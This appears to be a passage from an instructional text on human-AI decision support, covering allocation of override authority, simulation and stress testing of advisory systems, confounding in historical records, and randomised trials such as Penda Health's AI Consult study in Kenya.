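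Operators who cannot change a decision have little reason to investigate it. Athey, Bryan and Gans use an economic model to study this trade-off in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. An AI may choose more in line with the employer's interests, but the employer may also need the employee to find out which option is better. In the model, that need strengthens the case for giving the employee the final decision. The employer may even invest less in making the AI reliable, presumably because employees would leave more of the work to a very reliable one.

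Assigning authority by type of case makes more sense than giving either side the final decision in every case. The car-parts merchants, for example, could decide freely on growing products, where their overrides raised profits, but need a second opinion to override the tool on declining ones. Gaskell quotes the researchers' call for clear guidelines on when and how employees may override advice. Such guidelines are more useful than general encouragement to deviate.

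For the reactor, the operator could decide alone up to 190°C and give a reason for any refusal. Above that, the supervisor would decide. At 195°C the system would cut the feed unless the supervisor had cancelled it, and nobody in the control room could block the emergency shutdown at 200°C. Everyone would know these limits before the shift started, so the operator would not have to guess whether a refusal was allowed.

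Pay and discipline have to follow the same rules. A manager could review a random sample of decisions, seeing only what the operator knew at the time and not the result. The sample should include both accepted and refused advice, because otherwise following an obviously wrong recommendation would remain the safest choice for an operator.

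## Testing an advisory system before and after deployment

The strength of a speed correction and the temperature at which a reactor system takes over both depend on assumptions about how operators respond. A designer can check these assumptions in simulation, then against records, then with people working through past cases, and finally in a randomised trial on the job. The later tests cost more and can do harm, so the early ones should catch as many failures as possible.

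### Simulating operators who deviate

An adherence sweep simulates the process at adherence levels from 0 to 1 and compares each result with no advice. The original advice in the five-state example, with a discount factor of 0.5, gives these returns:

| θ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

A designer who simulates only full adherence sees the rise to 0.55 but misses the harm at every adherence level between 0 and 0.95. With a longer horizon, the harm extends to adherence levels close to 1, so the sweep needs extra points there.

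The next step is to add the responses that θ cannot represent. In an invented example, the best setpoint for a heating plant alternates between 40 and 60 every 40 minutes. Without advice, the operator leaves the setpoint at 50, which is always off by 10.

| Simulated operator | Average error |
|---|---|
| No advice | 10 |
| Follows exactly | 0 |
| Switches: follows on half the days, otherwise stays at 50 | 5 |
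| Does the opposite in one 40-minute period out of five | 4 |
| Holds 5 above the advice | 5 |
| Follows 15 minutes late | 7.5 |
| Follows 15 minutes late and holds 5 above | 10.6 |
| Follows 25 minutes late | 12.5 |

With either a 15-minute delay or an offset of 5, the advice is still better than none, but with both it is worse than none. Testing one deviation at a time would miss this, so the test report should state the conditions under which the system does worse than no advice. Here, those are a delay of more than 20 minutes, or a delay of more than about 13 minutes combined with an offset of 5.

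### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation is slow to find rare failures. If a near collision happens once in 100,000 encounters, a designer needs about 100,000 runs to see one. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, searches for failures instead. A learning algorithm controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as the wind or another pilot's turns, and tries to cause a failure. Its reward has three parts:

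- a fixed reward if the run ends in a failure
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not, so that near misses guide the search
- at every earlier step, the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose

The last part steers the search towards likely failures, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose one route to a collision needs two slow responses, each with probability 0.1, and another needs a single violent manoeuvre with probability 0.001. The logarithms for the first route add up to −4.6, while the logarithm for the second is −6.9, so the first route, which is ten times as likely, scores higher.

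Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, the newer aircraft collision avoidance system, using a search designed to cause failures. The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Because of the search's design, these figures are not failure rates. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found no near collisions.

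Several failures involved pilot delay. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted, so the pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft. In others, the pilot first manoeuvred against the resolution advisory (RA) and then obeyed it. Some of the three-aircraft failures happened because all three pilots complied when the system told them to fly at the same vertical rate, which gained them no separation.

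The method can also run two systems side by side and look for scenarios in which only one fails. Of the 2,700 encounters Lee and colleagues examined, 10 had scenarios where only ACAS X failed, and 22 had scenarios where only TCAS failed. A designer could use "no advice" as the second system to find the most likely ways that the advice itself causes an accident.

The simulated pilots always obeyed, five seconds after a first resolution advisory and three seconds after a later one, so the search could not find failures caused by a pilot refusing or responding weakly. A full test of an advisory system should also vary the operator's delays, offsets and refusals, with probabilities taken from logs. Even then, a search that finds no failures does not prove that the system is safe.

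### Why historical records mislead

One way to test new advice is to search years of hospital or plant records for cases where operators, who never saw the advice, happened to do what it would have recommended. A well-known example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*. They trained it on records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, to recommend one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) every four hours. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors' doses matched its recommendations.

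Worthless advice can produce the same pattern. Suppose an algorithm recommends a low dose for everyone, and the dose doesn't affect survival. Of 1,000 patients, 800 are mildly ill, and 10% of them die. The other 200 are severely ill, and 40% of them die. Doctors mostly give high doses to the severely ill.

| Dose given | Mildly ill | Severely ill | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, matching the advice | 720 | 40 | 88 | 12% |
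| High, differing from it | 80 | 160 | 72 | 30% |

Matching the advice has no effect, yet it appears to cut mortality by more than half. The same selection problem makes overrides hard to judge. The AI Clinician's recommendations do depend on the patient's condition, and an analyst can compare patients with the same recorded severity, but this comparison fails if doctors responded to something missing from the record, such as how a patient looked.

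Gottesman and colleagues (2019) raise this concern and another about sample size in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*. Three days of care contain 18 four-hour decisions. If doctors match the algorithm's choice 80% of the time, independently at each decision, they match all 18 for only 1.8% of patients. In a database of 10,000 patients, about 180 would have received the recommended treatment throughout.

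Later work on the AI Clinician examined its safety and how AI advice influences doctors. Festor and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards in sepsis treatment and found that the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than doctors in three of them, with no clear difference in the fourth. Nagendran and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, had 86 intensive-care doctors prescribe for patients described on a screen. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, and adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. Neither study could show whether the advice would help more patients survive.

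Tests on past cases are most useful when they include cases the system gets wrong. In the earlier experiment, nursing students and nurses each judged ten patients. The researchers argue in AI Frontiers that results should be reported separately for cases where the AI performs well, moderately and badly. If advice gains 1 point in each of 95 cases and loses 10 points in each of the other five, the average is a gain of 0.45 points, which hides the five serious losses. They also warn that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, so testing only the best operators is risky. They recommend a testing method they developed themselves, but their advice makes sense for any method.

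### The effect of offering advice and the effect of following it

A randomised trial avoids the selection problem because chance determines who gets the advice. Suppose a plant gives an advisory display to a random half of its operators, and 40% of those who have it follow the advice. Alarms last 30 minutes a shift without the display and 27 minutes with it. Offering the advice therefore reduces alarm time by 3 minutes a shift, averaged over everyone who received the display.

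If the other 60% gain nothing, the whole saving comes from the followers:

effect among followers = 3 / 0.40 = 7.5 minutes

Comparing followers with non-followers would overstate the effect of the advice. Suppose followers average 20 minutes of alarms and non-followers average 31.7, for an overall average of 27. The difference is 11.7 minutes, but 4.2 of those minutes are due to the followers being better operators to begin with.

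The figure of 7.5 minutes is correct only if the display has no effect on operators who don't follow its advice. But a display can also prompt operators to look at their instruments, and some may then solve the problem in their own way. If this saves each non-follower 2 minutes a shift, non-followers account for 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 of the 3 minutes, and followers gain (3 − 1.2)/0.4 = 4.5 minutes. If the display instead distracts non-followers and they lose 1 minute each, followers gain 9 minutes. A third group that gets an alert without a recommendation would help separate the effect of the advice from that of the prompt.

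A manager deciding whether to install the display needs the 3-minute figure, which includes operators who ignored the advice. The effect among followers shows how much the advice can help people who accept it. Doubling adherence would not necessarily double the saving, because the remaining operators may have refused advice that would not have helped them.

### A trial in court

Imai and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge received a risk assessment with a recommendation about release for a randomly selected group of arrested people, but not for the others. In the preliminary data, providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' later behaviour. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated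 as risky.

A later analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have been less accurate than the judge's decisions. By contrast, most judges in the earlier bail study did worse than an algorithm, so a result from one court and one algorithm may not hold in another.

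### Warnings in Kenyan clinics

Clinical officers, who train for three years plus an internship, see most patients at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check their notes as they work. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers optional advice. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up warning but can then leave the decision unchanged.

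Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. For the rest, it ran in shadow mode, recording its warnings without showing them. This provided a baseline for how often warnings would disappear anyway. In this group, 45–50% of visits started with a red warning and about 40% ended with one, probably because clinicians filled in missing details as they went.

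In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the warnings left 35–40% of visits in red, about the same as those who could not. Penda then began an active rollout. Colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and clinicians learned how their own rate compared with their peers'. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Penda had also made the tool much faster by then and adjusted its warnings, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

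Independent doctors then judged a sample of the notes for errors. The table shows how much lower the error rates were with the tool.

| Type of error | First month | After active rollout began |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The rise for treatment fits the change in how clinicians responded, but the two estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain the difference. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. After visits with the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% after visits without it.

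Sofi reports in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges* that two patients died whose deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI tool's alerts. Korom and colleagues report no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

### Better notes without clearly better health

A later trial at Penda, which ran from April to July 2025, mainly tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They assigned clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learned something from the tool would still know it when treating the next patient without the tool. The drawback is that patients who see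 the same clinician tend to have similar results, so they provide less information than the same number of patients who each saw a different clinician.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were consistent with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with the tool. A co-author told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because failures are rare in primary care.

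An expert panel was more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan in clinicians' notes as appropriate when the clinicians had the tool. But there was no detectable improvement in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the 1,000 warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, so counting only "followed" and "ignored" would have missed the most common response. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 195 cases of full adherence, which is unlikely, the panel still considered the response unjustified in at least 521 of the 805 cases where clinicians followed the warning partly or not at all.

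A study in Nigeria suggests that AI advice can improve health workers' notes more than it improves care. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had 21 health workers write a plan for each patient and revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician then examined the same patient and compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic doctors who saw only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

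Laboratory tests supported the physicians. The feedback led health workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections. It did not help them detect more of these conditions. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. For ethical reasons, they did not treat anyone, and they might have chosen more carefully if they had.

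Advice that tells people what to write will tend to improve what they write. A trial should therefore measure an outcome that does not depend on what people write, such as a laboratory result, the temperature of a reactor or the distance between two aircraft.

### What to monitor in service

A successful trial tests one version of the system with one group of operators, and both will change. After deployment, the first thing to track is adherence in contested cases, with partial responses counted separately. This requires an up-to-date baseline, since operators can learn from the advice. At Penda, the share of visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, so they had fewer warnings to follow. Where it is safe, the system can withhold advice in a small random share of cases and record what it would have advised. Those cases show what operators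 now do unaided, including whether their skills are fading.

Monitoring should include the outcomes of overrides. Serious events need immediate review, but they are too rare to show whether overrides generally help. Independent experts should also review a random sample of refused, partly followed and accepted advice, as the panel did with Penda's red warnings.

Drift is a lasting change in the process, the software or the operators, and it is hard to recognise in small samples. If adherence is normally 60%, chance alone will often move it by up to 10 percentage points in a sample of 100 contested cases, so a fall to 55% means little. A fall to 45% is worth investigating. Penda designed AI Consult so that its language model could be replaced, but earlier results may no longer apply after a replacement. A new version should run in shadow mode before operators see its advice.

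Rising adherence can look like success when operators are actually becoming less critical of the advice. Suppose 80 of every 100 contested recommendations are right. In the first quarter, operators follow 70% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so overall adherence is 60%. By the third quarter, they follow 75% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, and adherence rises to 74%. If we score this as in the earlier example, adding 1 for each right recommendation followed and subtracting 1 for each wrong one followed, the net gain falls from 52 to 46.

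Other signs are very fast acceptances and operators who never refuse. By the end of the 2025 Penda study, the tenth of clinicians with the fewest unresolved red warnings had almost no visits that ended with one. They may have been excellent clinicians, but the panel in the later trial judged 4% of red warnings to be unsafe or inappropriate, so someone who obeys them all will sometimes be wrong. A manager can include deliberately wrong advice in simulator training to see who notices, but giving it to operators on the job would be dangerous.

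The organisation should decide before launch which results will make it pause the advice. For the heating plant, the limit could be an average error of 10 over a week, because at that level operators would do as well by leaving the setpoint alone.
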